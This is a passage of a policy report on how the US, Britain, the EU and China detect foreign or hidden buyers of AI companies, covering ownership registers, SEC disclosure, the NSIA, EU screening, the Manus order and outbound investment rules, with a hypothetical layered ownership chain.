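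Since January 2025, companies in the British Virgin Islands have had to file their owners' names with the registrar. The ownership threshold is 10 percent, which is lower than in Britain or the United States. In 2025 the government also published a plan to give people with a legitimate interest access to this information.

Contrary to what most people would expect, Holdco might have to give Morrow's name to a local agent and a registrar on its offshore island, but Bidco, in Delaware, would not have to give it to the state or FinCEN.

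### An experiment with fake customers

The best evidence that rich countries can be laxer than tax havens comes from *Global Shell Games* (2014), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, across 182 countries, and recorded whether each firm asked for identification.

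The researchers randomly varied the emails to see what providers reacted to. Some customers came from rich countries with little corruption. Others claimed to work in government procurement in a country known for bribery, or for Islamic charities in a country associated with terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rules on identifying customers, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

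Of the providers who replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, such as a certified copy of a passport, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. These percentages leave out the many providers who never answered, who may have been cautious or just busy. The researchers therefore also calculated how many providers a customer would have to contact, on average, before one offered an untraceable company.

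| Type of country | Average number of providers contacted |
|---|---|
| Rich, developed countries | 7.8 |
| Developing countries | 12 |
| Tax havens | 25.2 |

An untraceable company was about three times as hard to get in a tax haven as in a rich country. Firms that set up companies in the Cayman Islands and Jersey were among the strictest, and American ones were among the least strict. This is probably because tax havens had faced years of foreign pressure to license these firms and make them identify their customers, while American firms could usually skip those checks legally. Reminding firms of the international standards made little difference to their answers.

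The experiment stopped at the first exchange of emails, so some providers who seemed careless might have asked for a passport before completing a sale. It is also more than a decade old and predates Britain's register, Delaware's rule for agents and the Corporate Transparency Act. The ranking may have changed since then, and Britain in particular has tightened its rules. In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act would have changed the result most, but it no longer applies to American companies.

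### How accurate are the registers?

A register can also fail because people enter nonsense. *The Companies We Keep* (2018), an analysis of the British register by the campaign group Global Witness two years after it opened, found about 4,000 supposed controllers under the age of two, and five people who together controlled more than 6,000 companies. Researchers could find these errors only because the data was public, and nobody outside the government can check FinCEN's database in the same way.

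More careful rules don't guarantee a useful register either. In 2022 Britain created a separate register for overseas entities that own British land and required an agent to verify the entries. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), Arun Advani and colleagues looked up the owners of about 152,000 properties held through overseas companies. For 71 percent of the properties, information about the ultimate owners was missing or not public. Often a company had correctly reported that a trustee held its shares, but the rules kept the people behind the trust out of public view. Lying seems to have been a small part of the problem.

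Both studies measure only what outsiders can see, and the second is about property, not takeovers. Neither shows how many of the plausible entries are false. For example, Morrow's lawyer, listed as the owner of one well-kept company, would look normal in either data set.

### When a lab's shares trade publicly

SpaceX and Anthropic are now listed, so the 5 percent disclosure rule covers each class of their voting shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes the reports investors file under this rule. An investor who wants influence files a long form, Schedule 13D, within five business days. The form lists the investor's citizenship or place of registration, the source of the money, the purpose of the purchase and any agreements about the shares. Passive investors can use a shorter form.

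This rule is more useful to a screener than most ownership registers because the threshold is 5 percent instead of the usual 25, the report is public, and both American and foreign buyers must file. Unlike FATF's definition, the rule's definition of a beneficial owner includes companies. It covers anyone who directly or indirectly has or shares the power to vote or sell the shares, so holding them through a nominee doesn't remove the duty to report.

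The rule also treats two or more people who act together to buy, hold or sell shares as one owner. Five investors with 3 percent each have nothing to report if they are independent, but if they have agreed to work together, they form a group with 15 percent and must file. The agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and courts can infer it from circumstances.

At the largest labs, though, 5 percent is a huge sum. It would be about $75 billion for Anthropic as a whole, and somewhat less for its Class A shares, to which the rule applies separately. Nonvoting shares generally don't count toward the threshold. A hidden investor with $10 billion of Anthropic stock would be far below it, but also far from having any control.

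#### How investors have avoided the rule

The crudest way to hide ownership is to buy shares through other people's accounts, as Michael Yin did with Lattice. The Texas brothers Sam and Charles Wyly used a more elaborate method. From 1992 they placed shares and options in companies whose boards they sat on into trusts on the Isle of Man, which held them through offshore companies. The trustees were officially independent but followed the brothers' wishes, and over 13 years the trusts traded in the companies' shares without the required disclosures. The SEC sued in 2010, a jury found against the brothers in 2014, and the court ordered Sam Wyly and his late brother's estate to pay about $300 million. The case shows that American courts will look past an offshore trust to the people who control it, but by then the arrangement had lasted more than a decade.

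Another method avoids owning the shares. In 2006 and 2007 a London hedge fund, The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), wanted influence over the American railroad CSX. It signed swaps, contracts under which banks paid it whatever it would have earned on CSX shares. The banks usually bought real shares to cover themselves, and TCI could hope that they would vote with it or later sell it the shares. The swaps covered about 14 percent of CSX, but TCI spread them among eight banks and didn't report them. In 2008 a judge ruled that TCI had used the swaps to evade the disclosure rule and had formed an undisclosed group with another fund. The judge still let the funds vote their shares because they had disclosed their position before the shareholders' meeting. Their candidates won seats on the board. An appeals court later left open whether such swaps normally count as ownership.

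Enforcement is regular, but most penalties are small. In September 2024 the SEC announced settlements with 23 companies and individuals over late reports, with fines from $10,000 to $750,000. In January 2025 it sued Elon Musk, alleging that he had reported his stake in Twitter 11 days late in 2022 and so saved at least $150 million on shares he bought in the meantime. Musk disputed the claim. He disclosed his stake within weeks of crossing the threshold, but in that time he bought more than $500 million of stock from sellers who didn't know about it.

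## How do Britain and the European Union treat a foreign buyer behind a local company?

Bidco's American appearance helps Morrow in the United States because CFIUS has no authority over a purely American deal. A local front is less useful in Britain, where the rules on buying AI companies apply to every buyer. A British Bidco would have to report its purchase of a British lab even if everyone believed its owners were British. The European Union screens only foreign investors, and until January 2028 its common rules mostly exclude those that buy through a company formed in a member state.

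### Britain's National Security and Investment Act

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 came into force on 4 January 2022. The Investment Security Unit, a team in the Cabinet Office, examines deals, and a minister decides whether they can go ahead. The Act covers British and foreign investors and has no minimum deal value, according to the law firm Katten's summary, *UK National Security and Investment Act*. In 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, the buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before completing the purchase.

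This duty arises when a buyer's share of a company or its votes rises above 25 percent, rises above 50 percent, or reaches 75 percent. It also arises when a buyer gains enough votes to pass or block any class of shareholder resolution. A buyer in a sensitive sector that followed Dingli's steps at CMEC (25 percent, then 49.8 percent, then 100 percent) would usually not have to notify the first step, but would have to notify the other two.

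The Act also counts indirect holdings. If each owner in a chain has a majority stake in the company below, the person at the top counts as holding whatever the bottom company holds. In the earlier example, Morrow held 60 percent at each of four levels and would therefore count as holding 60 percent of the lab instead of 13 percent. Shares in a nominee's name count as belonging to the person behind the nominee.

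A minister can also "call in" (open a full review of) some deals that nobody has to notify. These include smaller stakes that give the buyer material influence over a company's policy, and purchases or licences of assets such as software, source code and algorithms. The power over assets probably covers a sale of model weights alone, which CFIUS may be unable to review. In 2022 the government used this power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company.

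#### Unapproved deals

Under British law, if a buyer completes a purchase that must be reported to the government without getting approval, the purchase is void, so the shares never legally changed hands. Completing it without approval is also a crime, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. Anyone who discovers the mistake later can apply for retrospective validation. An unreported American deal, by contrast, stands until the government acts against it.

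For Morrow, a void purchase would leave Bidco without valid votes to appoint the lab's directors. A bank that had lent against the shares would have no security. Sellers and lenders therefore have their own reasons to insist on a notification.

The minister can call in a completed deal within six months of becoming aware of it, but normally no later than five years after completion. The five-year limit doesn't apply if the buyer was required to notify the deal and didn't.

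#### What counts as AI

The current regulations define AI as technology that lets a device or software perceive its environment through data, interpret the data in a way meant to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions to achieve an objective. A company is in the mandatory sector if it researches AI, or develops or produces something that uses it, for at least one of three purposes:

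- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security

The rules set no minimum for computing power or company size. They almost certainly cover a frontier lab whose models recognise images and find software flaws. They may also cover an ordinary business that has adapted an AI tool for its own use. The government considers this scope too broad.

In March 2026, ministers announced a narrower definition in the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), a response to a public consultation. It would cover companies that create or modify AI systems, but not most of those that only use them. The planned changes don't include a threshold based on computing power, which some respondents wanted. The government is also reconsidering which kinds of AI testing to cover,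 and its decision could determine whether a buyer has to notify the government of the purchase of a small firm that tests a lab's unreleased models.

The change needs secondary legislation, which the government promised for later in 2026. In July, Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) still described the change as a proposal.

#### The latest figures

The figures below come from three law firms' summaries of the government's annual report for the year to March 2026: Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), Bristows' *NSIA report no 5* and Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026).

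| April 2025 to March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,324 |
| – mandatory | 1,135 |
| – voluntary | 147 |
| – applications for retrospective validation | 42 |
| Notified deals reviewed | 1,220 |
| Notified deals called in | 54 |
| Deals called in that nobody had notified | 6 |
| Final orders (conditions, a block or a forced sale) | 9 |
| Deals blocked outright | 1 |

Britain received nearly four times as many notifications as CFIUS did in 2025, although its economy is much smaller. This is probably because Britain requires notification in so many sectors, and from domestic buyers too. These rules create a lot of paperwork for harmless deals. The number of final orders fell from 17 the year before, which Dechert thinks may mean the government is becoming more selective.

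According to Knights' *The NSIA Annual Report*, defence accounted for 58 percent of notifications, and the third-placed sector, critical suppliers to government, for 20 percent. AI was not in the top three, so its share was at most 20 percent.

The 42 applications for retrospective validation suggest that dozens of buyers completed a deal before realising that they needed approval. The figure includes applications whether or not they were approved, and it leaves out buyers who never came forward. Clifford Chance also reports that 0.4 percent of notified deals ended in a final order. That would be about five deals, so several of the nine orders may have concerned purchases that officials found themselves.

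### A British company with Chinese funds behind it

FTDI, a company registered in Glasgow, designs chips for USB connections. On 7 December 2021, four weeks before the Act came into force, a British company called FTDI Holding bought 80.2 percent of it. The High Court's *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), the judgment in a later lawsuit, describes a chain much like Morrow's:

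Five Chinese funds → two companies, one in Hong Kong and one in China → FTDI Holding → FTDI

FTDI Holding existed only to make this purchase. JAC Capital, a state-backed Chinese private equity firm, ran all five funds as their general partner. Nobody had to notify the government of the deal at the time, but the Act lets ministers review purchases going back to November 2020.

Officials first looked into FTDI in the summer of 2022 because they had heard that a different Chinese company, Electric Connector Technology (ECT), might be buying it. The caseworker checked Britain's public company register, which showed that FTDI Holding had been the controlling owner since 7 December 2021 and that five new directors, four of them resident in China, had joined that day. In another department, an official who could read Chinese found press reports of FTDI Holding's purchase. But both officials were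 looking for ECT. When FTDI told them that ECT's deal had fallen through, the unit apparently closed the case.

The head of the unit learned about FTDI Holding on 23 May 2023. The minister called the deal in on 22 November, the last day of the six-month limit. On 5 November 2024, almost three years after the purchase, the government ordered FTDI Holding to sell its entire stake.

The government based the order on the risk that the owner could disrupt critical British infrastructure that uses FTDI's products. Officials also saw a risk that chip technology would go to China, but advised that an order would not be a necessary or proportionate response to that risk. FTDI had done its research and development in Singapore for about a decade, which may have influenced their advice. If a lab did its research in Britain, the government might give more weight to the loss of technology.

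FTDI Holding argued that officials had known about its purchase since 2022, so the call-in came too late. The High Court rejected this in July 2025. It held that anything the unit's staff know, even a junior caseworker, counts as the minister's knowledge. But staff become "aware" of a deal only when they realise both that it has happened and that it may need investigating. The caseworker had the relevant facts on file but had not made that connection. According to Lexis+'s *High Court dismisses judicial review challenge to FTDI divestment order*, the court also found that the order failed to give the reasons the law requires, but let it stand.

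The ruling helps the government against hidden buyers, because a clue that officials overlook doesn't start the time limit for acting. The drawback is that honest buyers can't assume an entry in a public register has started it. The case also shows the limits of ownership disclosure, since the register was accurate and free to search, but for months nobody at the unit drew the right conclusion from it.

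In the only earlier court challenge to an order under the Act, the buyer was also a British company. The government had ordered L1T FM Holdings UK to sell a broadband company because of concerns about the buyer's ultimate owners, who included Russians under sanctions. Shoosmiths' *Judicial review mandates full divestment of broadband company shares for national security* reports that the High Court dismissed the challenge, so British registration did not protect the buyer in either case.

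### The quarry that exposed a gap in EU law

The EU's first regulation on foreign investment screening, adopted in 2019, created a system for member states to share information and concerns about deals. A dispute over a Hungarian quarry showed that the regulation generally did not apply to foreign owners who bought through a company in the EU.

Xella Magyarország, a Hungarian maker of concrete building products, wanted to buy all of Janes és Társa, a Hungarian company that extracts gravel, sand and clay. Milek (2023), in *FDI Screening Regulation and ‘Indirect’ Foreign Direct Investments*, and the lawyers Ianc, Kemp and colleagues describe the owners above Xella:

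Irish citizen → Bermuda company → Luxembourg company → German company → Xella

Hungary blocked the purchase under a law that treated Xella as a foreign investor because of the Bermuda company. On 13 July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in Case C-106/22.

The 2019 regulation defined a foreign investor as a person or company from outside the EU. Xella was a Hungarian company, so the regulation did not cover the purchase it made, regardless of who owned Xella. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Check out my gravel pit* (2023) notes an exception for circumvention, meaning an artificial arrangement that doesn't reflect economic reality. The exception might cover a Bidco with nothing but a mailbox, but circumvention would be harder to show if Bidco had an office, staff and customers.

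Hungary's own law then had to respect freedom of establishment, the right under the EU treaties to set up or take over businesses in other member states. Any company formed in a member state and based in the EU has this right, even if its shareholders are foreign. Xella could rely on it because its parent companies were in other member states. A member state can restrict the right for reasons of public security, but only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The court held that a threat to local builders' supply of gravel, sand and clay did not meet that test.

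CEE Legal Matters' *ECJ Gives Its Judgment in the Xella Case* argues that the ruling significantly weakened national screening authorities because it left laws covering such indirect purchases open to challenge. That is true in principle, but the case for blocking Xella's purchase was unusually weak. The court accepted that securing supplies of fuel, energy or telecommunications in a crisis could justify a restriction, and a government could make a far stronger argument about the dangers of a frontier AI lab than about those of a quarry. The person who ultimately owned Xella was also an EU citizen.

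### The revised EU regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) covers investments by a "foreign investor's subsidiary in the Union" as well as direct foreign investments. Such a subsidiary is a company formed in a member state that a foreign investor controls directly or indirectly. According to the regulation's preamble, these deals carry the same risks as direct foreign investments. The EU adopted the regulation on 17 June 2026, and it entered into force on 16 July, but most of it applies only from 17 January 2028.

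The regulation would now cover Xella's purchase, since the Bermuda company counts as a foreign investor. But freedom of establishment still applies, because a regulation can't override the treaties. A government that blocks a purchase by an EU subsidiary therefore has to show a genuine and serious threat.

All 27 EU member states have screening laws, and Cyprus was the last to introduce one, in April 2026, according to Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026). Many of these laws already cover purchases by foreign buyers' EU subsidiaries, but they differ in scope and procedure. From 2028, every member state will have to require foreign investors to get approval before completing investments in a common list of sensitive activities.

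#### Which AI companies it covers

AI is on that list, but not every AI company. The target must research or develop technology for one of these:

- general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or AI systems based on them
- other general-purpose AI models, or systems based on them, that are suitable for space or defence uses

The terms come from the EU's AI Act. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that today's frontier models exceed. The EU list therefore covers the leading labs. It leaves out a company with a small model and no space or defence potential, which is covered only if its own country's rules go further. The British definition depends mostly on what a company's AI is for, so it includes some small companies that the EU list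 leaves out.

The new regulation doesn't set an ownership threshold. It covers any investment that gives the investor effective participation in managing or controlling the company, which can come from votes, contracts or board seats. It excludes purely financial stakes, so it would not cover passive investors like those on the Tomales Bay list. It does cover founding a new company, which the American rules don't, but member states don't have to require approval for it.

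#### Hidden owners and late discoveries

The regulation addresses fronts directly by defining a beneficial owner to include a person on whose behalf someone else makes the investment. Authorities must also consider whether the investor has an "opaque ownership structure", such as many layers of companies or nominee shareholders. They can demand information from anyone in the investor's chain of control, normally within 15 days. If they have reason to doubt the answers, they must take reasonable steps to check them before passing them on to other countries. The preamble's examples of these steps are modest, such as spotting obvious contradictions and obviously false or missing information, so a consistent false account from Morrow's lawyer might pass.

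If a buyer doesn't seek required approval, the authority must have at least 24 months after completion to review the deal and decide. Countries can allow longer, but one that adopted only the minimum could run out of time in a case like FTDI, where the decision came 35 months after the purchase. Countries must also be able to penalise buyers who fail to file.

#### Who decides

In the EU, the member state where the target is located decides whether to allow the purchase. Other member states can comment, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can issue an opinion, even if the deal was never reported to them. The deciding state must consider these views and explain any disagreement, but neither the Commission nor another member state can block the purchase.

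The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so protection depends on the country where a lab is based. A government that badly wanted the investment could approve a buyer that its neighbours considered dangerous.

### The same chain in three places

Suppose Bidco buys the whole of a frontier lab registered in the same place as Bidco. Morrow is a private investor from somewhere else, and Holdco is still registered on its offshore island.

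| | United States | Britain | European Union, from January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the government review the deal? | Yes, because Morrow controls Bidco | Yes, whoever controls Bidco | Yes, because a foreign investor controls Bidco |
| Must Bidco report it beforehand? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| What if it doesn't? | The deal stands, but CFIUS can review it at any time | The deal is void, and the minister has six months from learning of it to call it in | The country can penalise the buyer and has at least 24 months to review the deal |
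| Who makes the final decision? | The president | A minister | The member state |

The American and EU answers are useful only if someone knows that Bidco is foreign. Under the new EU rules, officials would have to trace the chain only as far as Holdco, not all the way to Morrow, because a company formed outside the EU counts as a foreign investor. In the United States, an offshore address alone doesn't settle whether a company is foreign.

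Even a British Bidco has to file and describe its owners. To stay hidden, Morrow would have to leave out part of the ownership chain or have the lawyer pose as the real owner. Either would be a crime, and the government could reopen an approval based on false information. The false filing would also give officials a written account to compare with company registers and bank records.

Officials might not make that comparison. The unit called in fewer than one in twenty of the notified deals it reviewed, and it clears most deals within 30 working days. A purchase by a British-looking buyer with a plausible owner could easily be among those cleared. Compulsory filing ensures that an official sees Bidco's name, but not that anyone questions what Bidco says about its owners.

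## How did China undo Meta's purchase of Manus?

In April 2026 China ordered Meta, the American owner of Facebook, to give up the AI company Manus, which had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore the year before. China applied look-through to the target, while American, British and EU officials apply it to the buyer. Meta had bought Manus in its own name, and Manus's offshore structure was public, so China disregarded a company's legal form without having to uncover an owner hidden behind a shell company.

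Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research or travel booking with little human help. Its software is built on Western companies' language models, so it isn't a frontier AI lab (China Money Network, *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through*, 2026).

### From Beijing to Singapore

The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun reconstructs the history of the company behind Manus in *Steering the Ship*, which calls the company "Project M". In April 2022 the main founder, Xiao Hong, set up a company in Beijing that launched an AI assistant. In 2023 the founders added a Singapore company for business abroad and a Hong Kong company, which owned a second Beijing company that developed Manus. Manus went on sale in March 2025 and reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within eight months.

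The company also raised $75 million from investors including Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. The US Treasury looked into whether Benchmark's investment had broken American rules. In June 2025 Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore, laid off much of its Chinese staff and stopped serving users in China. Holding companies in the Cayman Islands and Singapore now held the business.

Lawyers disagree about what remained in China. *The Manus Decision* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the original Chinese company as dissolved. Zhong Lun writes that the team in China gradually broke up but the Chinese companies still exist. Zhong Lun cites corporate registration records, so its version seems more likely. The difference matters because a government can more easily claim authority over a group that still has companies on its territory.

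### The purchase and the order

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion. In January China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the deal complied with Chinese law. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) office that runs China's foreign investment security reviews prohibited the investment and told the parties to undo it. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

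China's order came just under four months after the deal closed. That was far quicker than the British order on FTDI or the American order on Jupiter, but China had an easier task because Meta's purchase was public knowledge within days.

Chinese state television said the government was prohibiting a way of going abroad that it compared to taking a bath, according to *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东* (杨, 2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews. The English term is "Singapore-washing", which means a Chinese company moves to Singapore to shed its Chinese identity.

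### Who owns Manus now

By 11 June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to stop using the product, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Manus announced on 11 August that it was independent again.

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, and two Chinese venture capital firms, HSG and ZhenFund, agreed to buy Meta's stake in Manus. All three had backed Manus before Meta did, and Tencent was to become the largest shareholder. A person familiar with the matter told Chinese media that regulators had directed the change and that Tencent would still be an outside shareholder with a minority stake. On 8 October Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, announced that it had raised more than $500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars,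 lists Boyu Capital and IDG Capital as the lead investors and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund as participants. The size of each holding doesn't seem to be public.

Meta apparently got back roughly what it had paid for Manus in the buyback, according to *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). By then Manus's annual recurring revenue had reached $400 million to $500 million, partly thanks to Meta's advertising system. Butterfly Effect had reportedly been seeking a valuation of $4 billion for its new funding round, twice what Meta paid. The new owners may therefore have bought cheaply, although Manus has lost the advertising support that helped it grow.

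China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) reports that Manus plans to hire in China and abroad, so the order has partly reversed the company's departure from China. Nobody seems to have published how many employees stayed with Meta.

There also seems to be no public account of what happened to the code, or of whether Meta kept a copy. The known deletion is of customer data. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus told certain users it would erase data they had generated since 29 December, the day of the purchase, and gave them until 23 August to back it up. That fits an order to restore things to how they were before the purchase. But Meta had owned Manus for more than five months before the June reports of a data barrier, long enough for its engineers to learn how the product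 worked.

### The 2021 security review measures

China's legal basis was the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which took effect on 18 January 2021. Morgan Lewis calls the Manus order the first publicly confirmed use of them to unwind a cross-border AI deal. As Zhong Lun summarises Article 2, officials can review an investment if it meets three conditions:

- the investor is foreign
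- it invests in China directly or indirectly, for example by acquiring a Chinese company's shares or assets
- the investment affects or could affect national security

The security condition extends to "important information technology", and officials don't have to identify a particular controlled technology. The investor also doesn't need to control the company. According to Morgan Lewis, material influence over its staff, finances, technology or operations may be enough, so the measures could apply to a minority investor.

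A general review takes up to 30 working days. Officials can follow it with a special review of up to 60 working days, which they can extend by another 60 in special circumstances. The maximum is therefore 150 working days, or about seven months, roughly three months longer than CFIUS's normal maximum.

China also has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. The complaint was that technology had left the country, which made the catalogue the more obvious tool, but at the time of the decision it had no entry for AI agents, large language models or generative AI. The closest entry, added in 2020, covered technology for personalised recommendations, which poorly describes an agent that plans and carries out tasks. Unlike the security review measures, export controls also gave officials no power to undo a completed purchase.

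### Following the technology

The condition about investing in China is the difficult one, because Meta bought a company in Singapore. The decision, as quoted by DoNews, cites the law without explaining how it applied, so lawyers have had to reconstruct the reasoning. Morgan Lewis concludes that officials looked at where the company had developed the technology, where its engineers had gained their expertise, and how the intellectual property had left the original Chinese company. Because all of this pointed to China, the company's current address in Singapore didn't matter.

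Zhong Lun gives a legal argument for that result. Manus moved its team, algorithms and data abroad without the required approvals, such as an outbound investment registration, a technology export licence and a data security assessment. In Zhong Lun's view, the assets therefore still belonged to a Chinese enterprise, and Meta was indirectly investing in China when it bought the Singapore company. The founders' restructuring in 2023 had not triggered a review, because Chinese people still controlled the business afterwards.

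The argument that Manus needed an export licence for its AI agents looks weak if the export catalogue didn't cover them. The missing investment registration and data assessment may be better grounds, but it is a large step from a skipped filing to the conclusion that the assets never left. Zhong Lun also openly supports the policy. It warns that American companies could absorb China's best AI applications if others copied Manus, and advises Chinese AI companies to keep control of their key technology.

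Tracing a target's history does not help officials find a hidden buyer. If Morrow used a Chinese front company to buy a Chinese AI developer, the measures would apply in principle because they cover indirect foreign investment, but officials would still have to discover that Morrow was behind the purchase.

Zhong Lun believes the United States would do the same if a Chinese technology company indirectly acquired an American AI startup. That is probably true if the startup still operates in America, but it is less clear if the startup has moved everything abroad, because CFIUS can review a takeover only if the target is a US business.

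### The objections

China did not act retroactively in the strict sense, though critics most often complain that it did, because the deal had closed and the company had already left. The measures were in force more than a year before Xiao founded the first Beijing company, and they allow officials to reverse completed deals, as American law does. Meta could also have asked for clearance in advance, since the measures allow voluntary filing.

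The complaint about predictability is stronger. Before April 2026, investors could reasonably believe that a company with its headquarters, holding companies and staff in Singapore was outside a law on investment in China. They still don't know how far the principle extends. If engineers' training counts, officials could in theory claim authority over a company that Chinese graduates founded abroad. Officials also haven't said when a company that left China stops being Chinese. Morgan Lewis expects the risk to depend on how advanced the technology is and how many ties to China remain, which is sensible guidance but not a legal limit.

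Chinese officials can't enforce an order by seizing shares in a Cayman or Singapore company, but they can put pressure on anyone who still has something to lose in China. Morgan Lewis lists the buyer's suppliers and revenue there, the founders' families, and the company's remaining employees and customers. The pressure was evidently enough in this case, since Manus was independent within four months of the order, while Suirui kept Jupiter until a court intervened. A buyer and founders with no interests in China would be harder to pressure.

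China has since introduced a regulation on outbound investment that adds a broad national security review and penalties that can fall on individuals, according to Law360's *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk*. The regulation may allow officials to step in when a company like Manus leaves China, before any foreign buyer appears.

### American rules on investment in Chinese AI

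The United States also has rules for American investment in China. Since 2 January 2025, Americans and foreign companies they control have had to report some investments in Chinese technology companies and avoid others. Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) quotes the Treasury as aiming to cover investments likely to convey "both capital and intangible benefits".

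The U.S. Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the rule in force, treats a company as Chinese if it is registered in China, has its headquarters there or does business mainly from there. A company registered elsewhere also counts if Chinese citizens, companies or government bodies together hold, directly or indirectly, at least half of its shares, its votes or its board's voting power.

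For AI, the rule then depends on what the company's systems are for and how much computing power went into training them. It bans investment in a Chinese company that develops a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, the investor usually only has to report the deal. The rule also bans investment in companies that develop systems for military or mass-surveillance use, regardless of how much computing power went into training them.

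Manus showed how a company could fall outside these tests. It had an offshore structure, and it built on other companies' models instead of training a large one itself. It might still have counted as Chinese under the ownership test, but only if its Chinese founders and other Chinese investors together held half of it. According to *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, the Treasury struggled to justify its review of Benchmark's investment after Manus moved to Singapore.

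On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed a replacement, which Rhodium Group thinks is partly meant to prevent another case like Manus. The proposal calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

| | Current rule | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Also Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| Investment in companies developing AI | Banned, reportable or free, depending on use and computing power | Banned for any AI system, including agent software |
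| Ownership or control | At least half in Chinese hands | Also any company whose management a Chinese person can direct, by votes, contract or other means |
| Location | Registration, headquarters or principal place of business | Principal place of business also includes where the main activities are, wherever the formal headquarters is |

Suppose Chinese founders own 40 percent of a Singapore company, and American and European funds own the rest. The founders hold only two of the five board seats, but a contract lets them run the business. The company isn't Chinese under the current ownership test, because the founders have less than half of everything the rule counts. It would be Chinese under the proposal, because the contract lets them direct the management. The proposed test is closer to CFIUS's definition of control.

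The proposal would exempt investments of $50,000 or less and many financial ones, including stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang (*US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026). It wouldn't apply to past deals, according to the law firm Wiley Rein (*Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*, 2026). The public can comment until 7 December, and Congress has set a deadline of 13 March 2027 for the final version.

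A flat ban is easier to apply than a computing threshold, which loses its meaning as training methods improve. But it would stop Americans from investing in harmless AI companies, and investors from other countries could take their place. Manus's October funding suggests that the most attractive companies aren't short of money. The text of the proposal, the U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), records only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, covering both semiconductors and AI. In *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), WilmerHale expects more compliance work for funds and banks.

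The two countries' rules also conflict. Morgan Lewis describes American funds that require Chinese-founded startups to move their key staff abroad and stop serving Chinese customers, so that the startups no longer look Chinese to the Treasury. To Chinese officials, the same steps can look like an organised removal of technology. Morgan Lewis adds that once China claims authority over such a company, American regulators have a reason to regard it as Chinese. That goes somewhat further than the current American rule, which depends on ownership and location, not on which governments claim jurisdiction.

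Both versions of the American rule leave it to investors to find out whether a company is Chinese. Under the proposal, that would include finding any private agreement that lets someone in China direct its management.

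## Does merger control catch hidden buyers and deals that avoid a formal takeover?

Bidco's American registration doesn't exempt it from merger control, and a truthful competition filing for its purchase of the lab would name Morrow. But the officials reviewing the filing look for harm to competition, and a buyer with no other AI business causes none. Merger control is also hard to apply to a newer kind of deal, in which a large company hires a startup's best people and licenses its technology instead of buying the startup.

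### What buyers must report in the United States

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, the parties to a large deal must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before completing it. The agencies can end the wait early or extend it by demanding more documents. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) gives a preliminary total of 2,555 reported deals for the year to September 2026, about seven times the number of filings CFIUS handled in 2025.

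Whether a deal must be reported depends on its value and sometimes on the size of the parties. The 2026 figures below come from Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February* and Particle's *FTC Finalizes 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees Effective Feb. 17*.

| Value of the deal | Must the parties report it? |
|---|---|
| Up to $133.9 million | No |
| Above $133.9 million, up to $535.5 million | Only if one side has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million |
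| Above $535.5 million | Yes, whatever the size of the parties, unless an exemption applies |

A 5 percent stake in the hypothetical $2 billion AI company would cost $100 million and need no filing. A 25 percent stake, at $500 million, is in the middle band, where whether a filing is needed depends on who is buying. A 51 percent stake, at $1.02 billion, would need a filing, with a fee of $275,000 on the scale in Skadden's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026).

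### The ultimate parent entity

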